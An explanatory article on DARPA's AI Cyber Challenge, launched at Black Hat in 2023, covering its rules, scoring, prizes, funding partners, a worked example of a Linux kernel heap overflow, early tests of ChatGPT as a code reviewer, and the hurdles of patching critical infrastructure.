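# The Launch of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge at Black Hat, August 2023

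## What was announced at Black Hat in August 2023?

The White House and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat USA, a large computer security conference in Las Vegas. In the two-year competition, teams would build artificial intelligence systems that find and fix security flaws in software without human help. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to give competitors access to their models, and the prizes totaled nearly $20 million.

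DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has often used prize contests to advance technologies, most famously driverless vehicles. Jeff Moss founded both Black Hat and its sister event, DEF CON, which follows it in the same week and has its roots among hobbyist hackers. According to DARPA (2023), the two conferences bring tens of thousands of experts, practitioners and spectators to Las Vegas every August. DARPA planned to hold the competition's semifinal at DEF CON in 2024 and the final there in 2025.

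A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something it should not. A patch is a change to the code that removes the vulnerability and keeps the program working. Keeping it working is much of the difficulty, since a change that stopped the program from running would also stop attackers from exploiting the flaw. Fuzzing is a common automatic way to look for flaws, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watches for crashes. Someone still has to work out what caused a crash and write the patch. Open-source software has code that anyone may read, use and change. Volunteers maintain a good deal of it, and DARPA cited a Linux Foundation estimate that it forms part of roughly 80% of modern software stacks, in everything from phones to electrical grids.

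### A worked example: the Linux kernel

DARPA clarified what "find and fix" would mean in practice on 13 December 2023, four months after the launch, when it published the *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Request for Comments (RFC)*. The document contained draft scoring rules and a sample problem. To create the sample, the organisers took the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and restored a vulnerability that its developers had fixed in 2021.

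The flaw is in the code for TIPC, a protocol that computers in a cluster use to exchange messages. From September 2020, one computer could use it to send another an encryption key. The body of such a message has 32 bytes for the name of the encryption algorithm, then 4 bytes for the length of the key, then the key itself. The receiving kernel has to reserve memory for all this on the heap, the pool that a program draws on while it runs, and then copy it in. SentinelOne's *CVE-2021-43267*, by the researcher who found the flaw, explains that the kernel reserved memory according to the size in the message's header but copied as many bytes of key as the key-length field specified. It compared the two only after the copy, too late to prevent the damage.

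Suppose the header declares a 60-byte body, of which 36 bytes hold the name and the length field and 24 hold the key. The length field should be 24, but an attacker can set it to 500. The kernel then reserves 60 bytes and writes 536, and the extra 476 overwrite the memory next to the reserved block, which is a heap buffer overflow. The attacker can choose those extra bytes because the kernel checked only that the message was no longer than the packet carrying it, so a sender could declare a short message and put more data after it. SentinelOne warned that an attacker could use this to run their own code in the kernel and take over the whole machine, but only if a user had loaded the TIPC module, which Linux does not load automatically.

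To score for finding this flaw, a competing system would have to supply an input that triggers it. The organisers provide a test harness, a small program that passes data to the software under test, and a set of sanitizers, monitors that raise an alarm when a program does something forbidden, such as writing outside its reserved memory. The input must trigger the right alarm when passed through the harness; here, a key message with a false length would do. DARPA also required each system to name the harness, the sanitizer and the lines of code at fault, and lowered a team's score for rejected submissions. The rules were strict because DARPA wanted tools that needed less manual sorting than the method used to find this bug. The SentinelOne researcher had run a simple automated search of the kernel's code, which returned 60 suspicious places, and had then picked out the real one by eye.

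In 2021, human developers fixed the bug by moving the comparison before the copy. The kernel now checks that the message is long enough to hold the smallest permitted key, that the stated key length plus 36 bytes equals the size of the message body, and that the key does not exceed the maximum length. It discards any message that fails. DARPA's sample problem was slightly worse than the original bug because it had no check at all, while the original code had one that came too late. A repair must also let valid keys through, which a careless repair fails to do. When the organisers later released the full example, the AIxCC instructions included a trial repair that simply deletes three lines of the file. This stops the alarm, but the program then fails its functionality tests.

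The draft rules turned these demands into arithmetic. A patch's score was the product of three factors:

- functionality, worth 1 if the patch broke no feature, 0.5 if it broke one, 0.2 if it broke two and 0 beyond that;
- security, worth 1 if the tests no longer triggered the sanitizer and 0 if they did;
- style, worth 1.05 if the code passed an automatic quality checker cleanly and 1 otherwise.

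Because the factors are multiplied, a well-written patch that leaves the flaw in place scores zero. DARPA combined a system's total discovery score, V, and total repair score, R, across the whole contest as α × log(1 + V/α) + β × R, where α and β were constants to be set later. The logarithm makes each further discovery worth less than the one before, while repairs keep their full value. In DARPA's illustration, a system that found every flaw but repaired none could score at most 16.6 points out of 50, fewer than a system that found and repaired a quarter of them. Two multipliers then adjusted the result, one for accuracy and one for the range of flaw types a system could handle.

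The sample has an obvious weakness as a test of AI. Trail of Bits, a security company preparing to compete, pointed out in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* that commercial language models had almost certainly seen old, well-documented bugs like this one in training. A model might recall the repair without being able to devise one. DARPA had already ruled out using the published sample flaws in the semifinal, but other old bugs could raise the same problem. Trail of Bits asked DARPA not to build challenges from flaws disclosed before the models' training.

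### The Cyber Grand Challenge and what was to change

DARPA had run a similar contest before, the Cyber Grand Challenge, which it launched in 2014. Teams were asked to build cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find, prove and patch vulnerabilities on their own. More than 100 teams registered, and 28 reached the qualifying event in June 2015, where together they found flaws in 99 of 131 programs. On 4 August 2016, in Las Vegas, the seven best systems competed for eleven hours with no human intervention. Each had to defend its own software and attack its rivals'. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won $2 million and a place against human teams in DEF CON's hacking contest over the following days.

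The machines that competed in 2016 worked on software that the organisers had written for the contest. It ran on a simplified system with very few ways to exchange data with the outside world and a single source of randomness, which made it much easier to analyse. The programs could be intricate (one played chess, another simulated particle physics), but nobody depended on them. The machines' success was good evidence that a machine could do the whole job, from finding a flaw to patching it, but weaker evidence that it could do so in the large, complex software that runs a hospital or a bank.

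AIxCC was meant to close that gap. Trail of Bits called the new format much more realistic than the old one, because the challenges came from real software, included the source code and covered many programming languages. At least half would be in C or C++, the languages in which memory errors like the Linux one occur, and the rest might be in Java, Python, Go or several others. The teams would no longer attack each other, since every system would receive the same set of projects. The challenges were still not fully realistic, because the projects were modified versions of open-source programs and the organisers had planted the vulnerabilities in them.

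The other change was the arrival of large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained on vast amounts of text and code. Teams in 2016 had relied on fuzzing and on formal analysis of how a program runs. DARPA encouraged AIxCC competitors to combine these methods with language models however they saw fit, as long as nobody intervened once the systems were running.

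### The launch, 8 to 11 August

The White House briefed reporters on Tuesday 8 August, the day before the public announcement. The speakers included Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cybersecurity; and Perri Adams, the DARPA programme manager who would run the contest. According to Roll Call's *Defense agency holds contest for AI tools to boost cybersecurity*, Prabhakar described the four AI companies' role, and Adams said the winners must build a system that "can rapidly defend critical infrastructure code from attack". Roll Call placed the launch at DEF CON, but the White House and DARPA both said it was at Black Hat, and reporters in the room confirm this.

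Moss opened Black Hat on the Wednesday morning and told the audience that he was "completely burned out" on the subject of AI but had to talk about it anyway (Brumfield, *Postcards from Hacker Summer Camp 2023*, 2023). He then said he would do something he had never done before, and gave the floor to Adams. Infosecurity Magazine (2023) called it a surprise announcement. Adams argued that the promise of AI was not enough by itself and that the field needed a "forcing function" to bring leading people in AI and security together (Dark Reading, *DARPA Launches 2-Year Contest to Build AI Tools to Fix Vulnerabilities*, 2023). She described the goal as tools that could take in a piece of software, list its bugs and supply the fixes. On a press call the same day, DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, named the agency's earlier contest for unmanned vehicles as the model.

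The White House and DARPA both published releases that day. The White House presented the contest as part of its AI policy and said that up to 20 teams would advance from a qualifying event in spring 2024 to the semifinal, and up to five of those to the final. DARPA's release gave more detail for potential competitors, who could enter through a Funded Track for up to seven small businesses or an Open Track without DARPA money. Both releases named the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation project, as adviser to the challenge. The White House added that the foundation would help put the winning code to use right away. Neither release mentions ARPA-H, the US health research agency, which joined in March 2024.

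The last event of the launch was a panel at DEF CON, moderated by Adams and scheduled for 20 minutes at 14:30 on Friday 11 August. DEF CON's programme entry, *DARPA Announces an AI Cyber Initiative*, lists six panellists. Four ran all or part of security at their companies: Heather Adkins at Google, Vijay Bolina at Google DeepMind, Dave Weston at Microsoft and Matthew Knight at OpenAI. The other two were Michael Sellitto, who led Anthropic's work on geopolitics and security policy, and Omkhar Arasaratnam, the general manager of OpenSSF.

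The panel's advertised subject was the coming competition and the security problems of companies and open-source developers. Two panellists also gave their views in print at the launch. Sellitto told Dark Reading that AI was "not that far away" from being good at finding and fixing vulnerabilities, citing how quickly programmers had started using it to write code. In the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*, Arasaratnam called open-source software a core part of the nation's critical infrastructure.

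### A summer of AI measures, and a different contest at DEF CON

In July, the Biden administration had obtained voluntary commitments on managing AI's risks from seven companies, including all four of DARPA's partners. SecurityWeek's *White House Offers Prize Money for Hacker-Thwarting AI* lists the seven as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. At the time of the AIxCC launch, the administration was also preparing an executive order on AI, which Biden signed on 30 October. It also backed a public test of language models at DEF CON that same week.

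That test, the Generative Red Team Challenge, is easy to confuse with AIxCC. Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, to learn where it fails. In May, *AI Hacking Village at DEF CON This Year*, by the security writer Schneier (2023), listed the companies that would open their models to attack: Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Tomorrow's World Today (2023) reported that 2,200 people tried to get past the guardrails of eight models in 50-minute sessions. According to Axios' *Thousands of hackers are throwing the world's cyber arsenal at AI models* (2023), much of the exercise concerned "embedded harms", meaning flaws that occur without anyone tricking a model into bad behaviour.

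At DEF CON in 2023, people attacked AI models, whereas in AIxCC, AI systems were to repair ordinary software. The two dealt with different kinds of fault, although the overlap in sponsors, companies and even spokesmen (Sellitto talked to reporters about both) makes them look like one programme. The Linux overflow is caused by a missing comparison in one function, and a machine can check whether a patch has fixed it, but a language model that gives a harmful answer usually has no such line to correct.

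## Who provided the money and the models, and on what terms?

DARPA funded all the prizes announced in August 2023, according to a report from the launch by MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The four AI companies offered technology and staff time. Under DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024), the government owed winners nothing unless appropriated funds were available to pay them.

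### Who could enter

Teams could enter through a Funded Track or an Open Track. For the Funded Track, small businesses sent DARPA proposals under the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which US agencies pay small companies to do research. DARPA would choose up to seven of them and pay each $1 million. Open Track teams registered on the contest's website and covered their own costs. Infosecurity Magazine gave the original deadlines as 19 September 2023 for the Funded Track and 15 December for the Open Track, and reported that every team needed at least one US citizen or permanent resident.

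DARPA's March 2024 rules allowed team members of any nationality, although the White House had spoken of "competitors across the United States." Minors could join with a parent's permission, and each team's official representative had to be a US citizen or permanent resident. Team Atlanta, one of the finalists, included members from two South Korean universities and Samsung Research.

DARPA barred governments, its own staff and their households from entering. It also barred its "collaborators" (organisations that had signed a cooperative research agreement with it to support the contest) and their employees when acting in their jobs. An AI company therefore could not both supply the models and field a team.

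Both tracks led to the same qualifier, semifinal and final. Up to five teams would advance from the semifinal and win $2 million each, and the top three in the final would receive $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The semifinal prize was partly a development budget, since the winners would have to keep improving their systems for another year.

### Working out the prize total

Launch coverage put the money at $18.5 million, nearly $20 million or $25 million, but all three figures describe the same offer. The Linux Foundation's release gives $18.5 million, the sum of five semifinal prizes of $2 million each and three final prizes totaling $8.5 million. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America’s Critical Software* (2023) rounds this up to "almost $20 million" and separately lists $7 million for small businesses,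 which brings the total to about $25 million.

The two sums total $25.5 million. Infosecurity Magazine gave the total as $25 million, and the same figure appeared in The Register's headline, which is included in DARPA's *Challenge News and updates*.

DARPA raised the prize total by $4 million in December 2023 by adding two winning places at the semifinal. *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023), dated 14 December, announced that up to seven teams, "previously five", would each win $2 million at that stage and advance.

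| | August 2023 | From December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Small-business awards | 7 × $1 million = $7 million | 7 × $1 million = $7 million |
| Semifinal prizes | 5 × $2 million = $10 million | 7 × $2 million = $14 million |
| Final prizes | $8.5 million | $8.5 million |
| Total | $25.5 million | $29.5 million |

DARPA's headline prize total rose from $18.5 million at the launch to $29.5 million later, mostly because the agency changed what it counted. In August the small-business money was research funding, separate from the prizes. In December DARPA turned it into a prize and included it in the total.

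### Moving deadlines and a new small-business contest

The timetable changed several times before anyone competed. DARPA first extended the Funded Track deadline to 3 October. DARPA's *AIxCC News (10-26-23)* (2023) then announced that the track would reopen until 9 November and that Open Track registration would start on 1 December instead of 1 November. DARPA revised its launch release the same day to match, so the version now online differs slightly from the one reporters read in August. The revised release still lists 20 semifinalists and five finalists, as the White House and Linux Foundation releases do.

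On 13 December DARPA replaced the Funded Track with a Small Business Track. Companies that had already sent in a proposal had to apply again but could reuse their material. The new application was a one-page abstract and a paper of up to 20 pages. Government judges gave 35% of the marks for evidence that the idea was feasible, 35% for the technical approach, and 10% each for the abstract, the plan for releasing the code and the general quality of the submission.

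On 11 March 2024, DARPA (2024) named the seven small businesses that would each receive $1 million: Shellphish, Trail of Bits, Zellic, LACROSSE, 42-b3yond-6ug, VERSATIL and PANACEA. It scheduled the payments for 18 March and closed semifinal submissions on 15 July, so the companies had less than four months to build with the money. Four of them reached the final: Shellphish, Trail of Bits, LACROSSE and 42-b3yond-6ug. The other three finalists, including the eventual winner, Team Atlanta, had entered through the Open Track without this funding.

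DARPA also merged the qualifying round into the semifinal to widen participation and give teams more time. This removed the cap of 20 semifinalists. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study written partly by the competition's organisers and finalists, reports 42 entrants.

### What the AI companies contributed

In their launch releases, neither the White House nor DARPA put a value on the four AI companies' help or said how much model access each team would get. The December announcement was a little more specific. The companies would give eligible teams credits for language models and computing, and help design the test problems.

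The first credits were small. For the 2024 semifinal, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every team $5,000 in credits, and Microsoft gave Azure cloud computing credits, which DARPA (2025) also valued at $5,000. Google capped its contribution at $1 million in *Supporting competitors for DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, published the week before the semifinal. At $5,000 a team, Google would have reached that cap only with 200 teams.

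These credits were for building and testing. During the semifinal, a system could spend only $100 on calls to commercial models for each challenge, and had four hours to finish, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025). The permitted models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Microsoft provided computing and advice.

The seven finalists had far more to work with in 2025, from several sources:

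| Available to each finalist | Amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Model credits for development | $150,000 | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, $50,000 each |
| Azure computing for development | $100,000 | Allotted by the organisers |
| Azure computing in the scored round | $85,000 | The organisers |
| Model use in the scored round | $50,000 | Not stated; the organisers supplied the access keys |

Three companies each donated $50,000 to each team for development. A separate $50,000, which Zhang and colleagues reported alongside the $85,000, was the most a team could spend on models while its system was competing. DARPA specified in its *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) that the organisers paid for the cloud computing in each round. For the models, it specified only that the organisers would provide the keys and count usage at the companies' public prices. The companies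 may also have paid for this usage, but DARPA did not say so.

Axios reported that each of the four companies contributed more than $1 million in credits, much more than DARPA's figure of $350,000 each from three of them. DARPA's figures total $1.05 million, so Axios may have mistaken the combined sum for each company's share. DARPA's account is more reliable because it gives the amount per team and the agency repeated it in August 2025.

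If each of the 42 entrants drew $20,000 in credits for the semifinal, the companies' known donations over the two years were worth about $1.9 million at list prices, compared with $29.5 million in government prizes. The $1.9 million excludes their engineers' time, which nobody priced, and any share they paid of the cost of using the models in the scored round.

Teams could use the credits only for the competition and had to follow the companies' terms of service. They also had to record how their systems used the models, including inputs and outputs, and share the records with the organisers. If a system overspent its budget in a round, nothing it submitted afterwards counted.

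DARPA made the finalists less dependent on the three model companies by letting them bring their own models, which it had not allowed in the semifinal. A team had to get its model approved a week before the round, run it on Azure and give the organisers what they needed to reproduce it. Few teams seem to have relied much on this option. Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed how the finalists wrote patches, found one team that had fine-tuned a model, a version of Meta's Llama, to retrieve relevant code.

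### ARPA-H joins in March 2024

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) joined the challenge more than seven months after the launch, though many accounts name it as a launch partner. Its first visible involvement came when one of its experts helped judge the small-business papers. On 21 March 2024, DARPA (2024) announced that ARPA-H was joining and committing $20 million to reward top performers and help bring the resulting tools into medical devices, hospital IT and biotech equipment.

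ARPA-H's $20 million did not raise the prize total from $29.5 million to $49.5 million. The announcement described the partnership as expanding the prize pool, but the rules DARPA issued eight days later still listed a total of $29.5 million. DARPA (2024) gave the same figure in August, after the semifinal, and the prizes it later awarded also add up to $29.5 million. ARPA-H may have paid for some of them, or kept most of its money for work after the contest. DARPA did not publish a breakdown with these announcements.

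*AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025) reports that, at the end of the competition, the two agencies offered a further $1.4 million in prizes to teams that built their tools into real software relevant to critical infrastructure. Trail of Bits (2025) put the offer at $200,000 for each of the seven teams. If all of them earned it, the total prize money would reach $30.9 million.

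ARPA-H had also promised to make sure that the contest covered health care. At least three of the 24 open-source projects in the final were medical software: dcm4che and Dicoogle, which handle medical images, and a tool that converts health records between formats. According to the list that Zhang and colleagues compiled, the organisers planted no vulnerabilities in these three, so a system could earn points for a discovery there only by finding a real flaw.

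### OpenSSF and the duty to publish the code

OpenSSF served as an adviser, and DARPA mentioned no money from it in its announcements. At the launch, its role was to guide teams towards problems that mattered for infrastructure and the software supply chain, and to help put the winning code to use. By December 2023, it was also working with DARPA on the challenges, which they modelled on publicly recorded vulnerabilities.

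Neither launch release mentions a requirement for teams to publish their code. The rules included one by 26 October 2023, when DARPA recorded an update to it. The March 2024 version required any team that accepted a $2 million semifinal prize to release its semifinal and final systems within two weeks of the final, under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the usual definition of open source. If a team failed to do so, DARPA could disqualify it and publish the code itself.

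The duty to release code began only after the semifinal, so a small business eliminated in the first round could keep its $1 million without releasing its code. The duty did not cover intellectual property that a team had owned before the contest began in March 2024, or commercial products that its system relied on, which include the language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anyone may download and change a finalist's system, but running it as designed can still require paying one of those companies for access. A team that trained its own model for the final had to release the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but not the training data.

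Four of the seven finalists published their systems on 8 August 2025, the day DARPA announced the results, and DARPA said the other three would follow within weeks. It also planned to release the challenges, the contest software and the records of how the systems behaved, so others could repeat the tests.

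## Why did the government think AI could secure critical infrastructure?

Officials argued that infrastructure runs on more software than people can check by hand, that much of this software is shared, that AI had become useful with code, and that attackers were already using AI. No single source made the whole argument, which came in parts from Adams, Neuberger and the launch releases.

### The official argument

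On a press call for the launch, Adams said that defenders faced "a daunting maze of technology" without tools "capable of security at this scale", MeriTalk reported. She wanted systems that could defend any kind of software, including the code in life-saving medical devices. Skilled people could already find and repair flaws like the Linux overflow, but they could not do it for all the code that matters.

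DARPA pointed out that most of the code in need of protection is open source. The 80% figure it cited is a share of software stacks, whereas *The Security of the Open Source Software Digital Supply Chain* (Perlow, 2020), written for the Linux Foundation, estimated that open-source code makes up 70% to 90% of any given piece of modern software. Many products use the same open-source library, so a single fix to the original can protect all of them, provided that each product adopts it. Cheaper repairs would help less if every operator ran its own code, because each would need its own repair.

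The claim that AI had become good enough with code got the least support at the launch. Adams spoke of "promising new AI-enabled capabilities" and of significant potential "when used responsibly". Neither launch release cited a test in which an AI system had found or repaired a real vulnerability.

"Cybersecurity is a race between offense and defense," Neuberger told Reuters, adding that malicious actors were already using AI to find vulnerabilities faster and to build malware. Siddiqui (2023), in *White House launches AI-based contest to secure government systems from hacks*, quoted no example from her, but noted that Canada's cybersecurity chief, Samy Khoury, had made similar remarks in July. The uses Siddiqui attributed to Khoury were phishing emails, malicious code and disinformation, and did not include finding unknown flaws in software, the focus of AIxCC.

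Neuberger said there was "no magic one shot" that would secure the nation and that defence always had to be one step ahead, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive.

### Why a prize?

Alongside the AIxCC competition, DARPA paid researchers to build tools through a sister programme, INGOTS (Intelligent Generation of Tools for Security). Adams managed both, and DARPA was evaluating proposals for the three-year INGOTS programme in September 2023. MeriTalk described its aim as a pipeline in which software and people work together on the severe flaws that attackers can chain into one attack. AIxCC was more ambitious because its systems had to work without people.

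McHenry, DARPA's deputy director, explained the choice of a prize by citing the agency's Grand Challenge for unmanned vehicles, which he said jump-started the field of self-driving cars and showed what machine learning could do. He called prizes a "great tool for forming new technology ecosystems", especially for groups that are not traditional defence contractors. Adams called for a "forcing function" for much the same reason.

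The comparison is a good argument for starting a field, since both contests set a public goal and paid for results, leaving the method to the competitors. But it is a poor guide to how soon the results would be used. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out in 2026 that the self-driving cars that came out of DARPA's first contest in 2004 took years to reach the market. The White House promised that the winning code from the AI Cyber Challenge would be "put to use right away".

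### What language models could do with code in 2023

Six months before the launch, Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security company NCC Group, had tried ChatGPT as a code reviewer and advised against using it. *Security Code Review With ChatGPT* (Anley, 2023) used samples from Damn Vulnerable Web Application, a deliberately flawed program for teaching security. The program contains the same flaw in several versions, from unprotected to fully repaired, so testers can check whether a reviewer tells them apart.

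Anley chose command injection. The sample page asks the user for an internet address and has the server run a standard command, ping, to check whether it responds. In the weakest version, an attacker can type a semicolon and a second command after the address, and the server will run that too. ChatGPT identified the flaw, including where the input came in and which function made it dangerous. It also listed the flaw twice under different names and reported another that had no basis in the excerpt. Anley found ChatGPT's answer useful on the middle version, which strips out two of the symbols used to join commands.

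ChatGPT failed on the safe version of the code, which accepts only four numbers separated by dots. It reported four vulnerabilities, all false, including that the code did not check its input. Anley then reduced the problem to three lines. The first copies the user's input into a variable, the second overwrites that variable with the letter x, and the third runs the command. Nothing the user types can reach the command, but ChatGPT reported that an attacker could control it.

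ChatGPT could also write repairs, which Anley found remarkable. Its repair of the weakest version stopped the command injection, but it left a second flaw open, used a function that the programming language was phasing out, and added an early exit that might have disrupted the rest of the program. The question and answer together were also limited to 4,096 tokens (word fragments), enough for a few hundred lines of code at most. Anley regarded the test as a quick experiment not to be taken too seriously, but it was an easy one, since ordinary rule-based scanners catch these flaws reliably.

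A larger test in April gave a worse result. Cheshkov, Zadorozhny and Levichev (2023), in *Evaluation of ChatGPT Model for Vulnerability Detection*, asked GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, whether each of 308 Java functions contained a vulnerability. The functions came from open-source projects, and half were vulnerable while the other half were repaired versions of the same functions. GPT-3.5 flagged 80% of the vulnerable functions, but its precision was 0.51, meaning that barely half of the functions it flagged were vulnerable. That is about 123 correct flags and 118 false ones, so it also flagged roughly three-quarters of the 154 repaired functions. An older model, a version of GPT-3, flagged almost everything. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to name the type of flaw, it was right for six out of 60 vulnerable functions.

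Cheshkov and colleagues were cautious about generalizing from this result. Their sample was small, they had not prompted the models to reason step by step, and they suggested repeating the work with GPT-4. Later in the year, *Exploring the Limits of ChatGPT in Software Security Applications* (2023) reported impressive results on synthetic code, meaning examples written to contain a flaw. Even on such code, the paper shows ChatGPT missing an out-of-bounds write in a C program, the same broad kind of memory error as the Linux overflow.

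When Sellitto told Dark Reading that models were close to being good at this work, he was therefore forecasting from how quickly programmers had taken up AI. He worked for one of the contest's partners, so he was not a neutral judge, and writing code is a different skill from finding flaws in it. Adams was more cautious, saying in a webinar on 14 September that language models had found vulnerabilities "in some cases", but that "there's still significant progress needed", and that the challenge would be to combine them with traditional techniques.

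That combination is the best answer to the tests of early 2023, in which Anley and Cheshkov's team had asked a model to judge code by reading it, with no way to check its answer. An AIxCC system could run the program. If a model wrongly suspected the safe version of Anley's page, the system would use some computing time trying to trigger the flaw, fail, and drop the claim. This kind of check can't find flaws that the model overlooks, so a system would still need fuzzing or a better model for those. The evidence of 2023 was therefore a reason not to hand security reviews to a chatbot, but it left DARPA's actual proposal largely untested. The models soon improved. By 2026, Tyler Nighswander of Theori, one of the finalists, was telling Cybersecurity Dive that AI could do in hours a security assessment that used to take several people six months.

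### From better code to safer infrastructure

Even if an AI produces a correct patch for an open-source library, a power plant that uses the library is no safer until the library's maintainers accept the patch, the manufacturers of the plant's equipment build it into their products and test them, and the plant installs the new version. AIxCC scored none of these steps.

Two months after the launch, CISA (2023), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published a fact sheet with the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Treasury on open-source software in industrial control systems, the computers that run physical processes such as manufacturing. It makes plain how much can go wrong on the way:

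- Open-source code often sits inside closed commercial products, so an operator may not know that a vulnerable library is there.
- Many plants have to run almost without interruption, and restarting a system to apply a patch can be expensive.
- A change to one library can upset other software that depends on it.
- In some industries a regulator has to approve the patch, or the patch can take a system out of the state that was certified as safe.
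- The patch itself may be hostile. Attackers have spread the Havex malware through genuine installers for industrial software, and the updated equipment kept working normally with a back door in it.

The problem is worse in older software. Perlow reported that many commercial applications contain old open-source packages that are no longer maintained, and fixing the current version of a library does not help a product that uses a ten-year-old version. Some attacks do not begin with a software flaw. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, which CISA cites, the intruders first sent phishing emails to people on the office network, then moved from that network to the control systems.

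Hospitals are an especially hard case. Makers of consumer products may patch a weakness in days or weeks, but health-care technology "can take over a year to patch at scale", according to *UPGRADE*, ARPA-H's page on its hospital security programme. Jim O'Neill, deputy secretary of the US health department, put the average at 491 days, compared with 60 to 90 in most other industries, according to CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* (2025). The systems in the 2025 final took 45 minutes on average to produce a patch. If the rest of the process stays the same, writing a patch weeks faster shortens the 491 days only slightly.

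Andrew Carney, who managed UPGRADE for ARPA-H and later also oversaw AIxCC, explained the delay to Healthcare Dive. A company with hundreds of thousands of employees can run on a few operating systems and move all its machines towards the same set-up. A hospital buys from too many suppliers to do this, and Carney said water filtration plants have the same problem because each is unique. Hospitals also have no quiet hours when they can switch systems off. He argued that a city can cope with a few hours without power, but a few minutes without patient records may harm someone in critical condition.

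In August 2023, the White House expected OpenSSF to help put the winning code to use. Siddiqui went further and described OpenSSF as "in charge of" that work, but the Linux Foundation's release did not mention deployment. OpenSSF was well placed to bring a tool to open-source maintainers, but it had no control over when a water company updates its pumps.

A better reply is that developers can fix some flaws before the software reaches the plant, by running such a system while they are still writing the code. Adams said in September 2023 that DARPA would design the systems to fit into the software development process, and Carney expressed the same hope at the end of the contest. This helps with new code but does little for a scanner or a pump controller that a hospital or utility bought years ago and means to keep.

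ARPA-H took on that older equipment with UPGRADE (Universal Patching and Remediation for Autonomous Defense), which it announced in 2024, after joining AIxCC. ARPA-H planned to invest more than $50 million and to cut the time between detecting a flaw in a device and safely installing a patch to "a matter of days". The plan relies on digital twins, which are detailed software models of a hospital's equipment. The system would probe the model for weaknesses, obtain or write a fix, test it on the model, and only then install it on the real devices with as little interruption as possible. This would let a hospital check whether a patch breaks an infusion pump without risking one that a patient is using. Carney wanted the system to work first for small rural and safety-net hospitals, reasoning that scaling up would be easier than scaling down.

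ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* later named ten teams, which would initially share up to $43 million. One was led by Trail of Bits, an AIxCC finalist. The company had to build an entirely new system for medical devices, Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2026, because they usually come with binary code, the machine-readable form of a program, and without the source code that AIxCC had supplied. Infrastructure operators were also slow to sign up. Theori had agreements with "fewer than five", and Nighswander blamed red tape, unfamiliarity with the technology and some firms' belief that their own security staff were enough.

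### The same tool in an attacker's hands

An AIxCC system proves that a flaw exists by producing an input that triggers it. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) calls these proofs the foundation of the scoring, because they show that a vulnerability is real. They spare defenders the false alarms that spoiled ChatGPT's reviews. They are also useful to an attacker, who would otherwise have to find the flaw and work out how to reach it.

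Such an input is not yet a working attack. For the Linux flaw, a message with a false length was enough to set off the alarm. To take over the machine, an attacker would also have to choose overflowing bytes that did something useful, which the contest did not require. That remaining work is largely a matter of effort. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* adapts the magician Teller's remark about magic: sometimes a vulnerability is just someone spending more time on a bug than anybody would reasonably expect. Automation makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to put in that time.

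At the White House briefing, Neuberger said the challenge would help defenders by "being able to quickly exploit and fix software vulnerabilities", Roll Call reported. "Exploit" is an odd word for a defensive programme, and she may have meant only "find". But the literal meaning also fits, because the systems had to trigger a flaw before repairing it.

Officials treated attackers' interest in the same ability as a reason to go ahead. An administration official speaking anonymously at the briefing said that criminals and spies were aiming to use AI to find vulnerabilities more quickly, and that the contest was meant to "catalyze a larger community of defenders". DARPA also steered the teams towards defence by favouring patches over discoveries in its scoring. But somebody who downloads a finished system can ignore its patches and use it only to find vulnerabilities. The launch releases did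 not raise that possibility, beyond Adams's phrase about responsible use in the DARPA release.

DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, defended the open release of the systems in 2025 by arguing that defenders needed an edge while adversaries were using AI to amplify their attacks, according to DARPA. This argument is persuasive about capable states, which could build something similar themselves, but weaker about criminals who could not. Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive in 2026 that the same tools offered attackers a potential advantage if they got access to the same data, and everyone has the code for open-source software.

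Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends a good deal on how quickly operators install patches. Attackers can use a public patch to find the flaw it fixes. The Linux repair added a few checks to one function, and anyone who compared the two versions could see what had been missing. An operator that updates within days faces little risk from this, but a hospital that takes 491 days gives attackers that long to exploit the flaw.

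## How was the launch received, and did events bear the reactions out?

Most of the security experts who commented by name approved of the contest. Schneier (2023), in *White House Announces AI Cybersecurity Challenge*, called it "a great idea" and said he had been a big fan of DARPA's 2016 event. He added that China had been "doing this every year since 2017", but he gave no source and may have meant contests like the 2016 one, in which machines attacked each other. His remark is therefore weak evidence that China already had a contest in automatic repair.

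In NCC Group's *White House announces AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) at Black Hat USA* (2023), Thomas Atkinson, a managing consultant at the firm, welcomed the government's funding at what could be "a key point in our history". But he cited his colleague Anley's tests of ChatGPT and wondered how valid the results would be if teams relied on generative AI. Security Boulevard's *DARPA AI Cyber Challenge Part of White House Plan* quoted his welcome but omitted this reservation.

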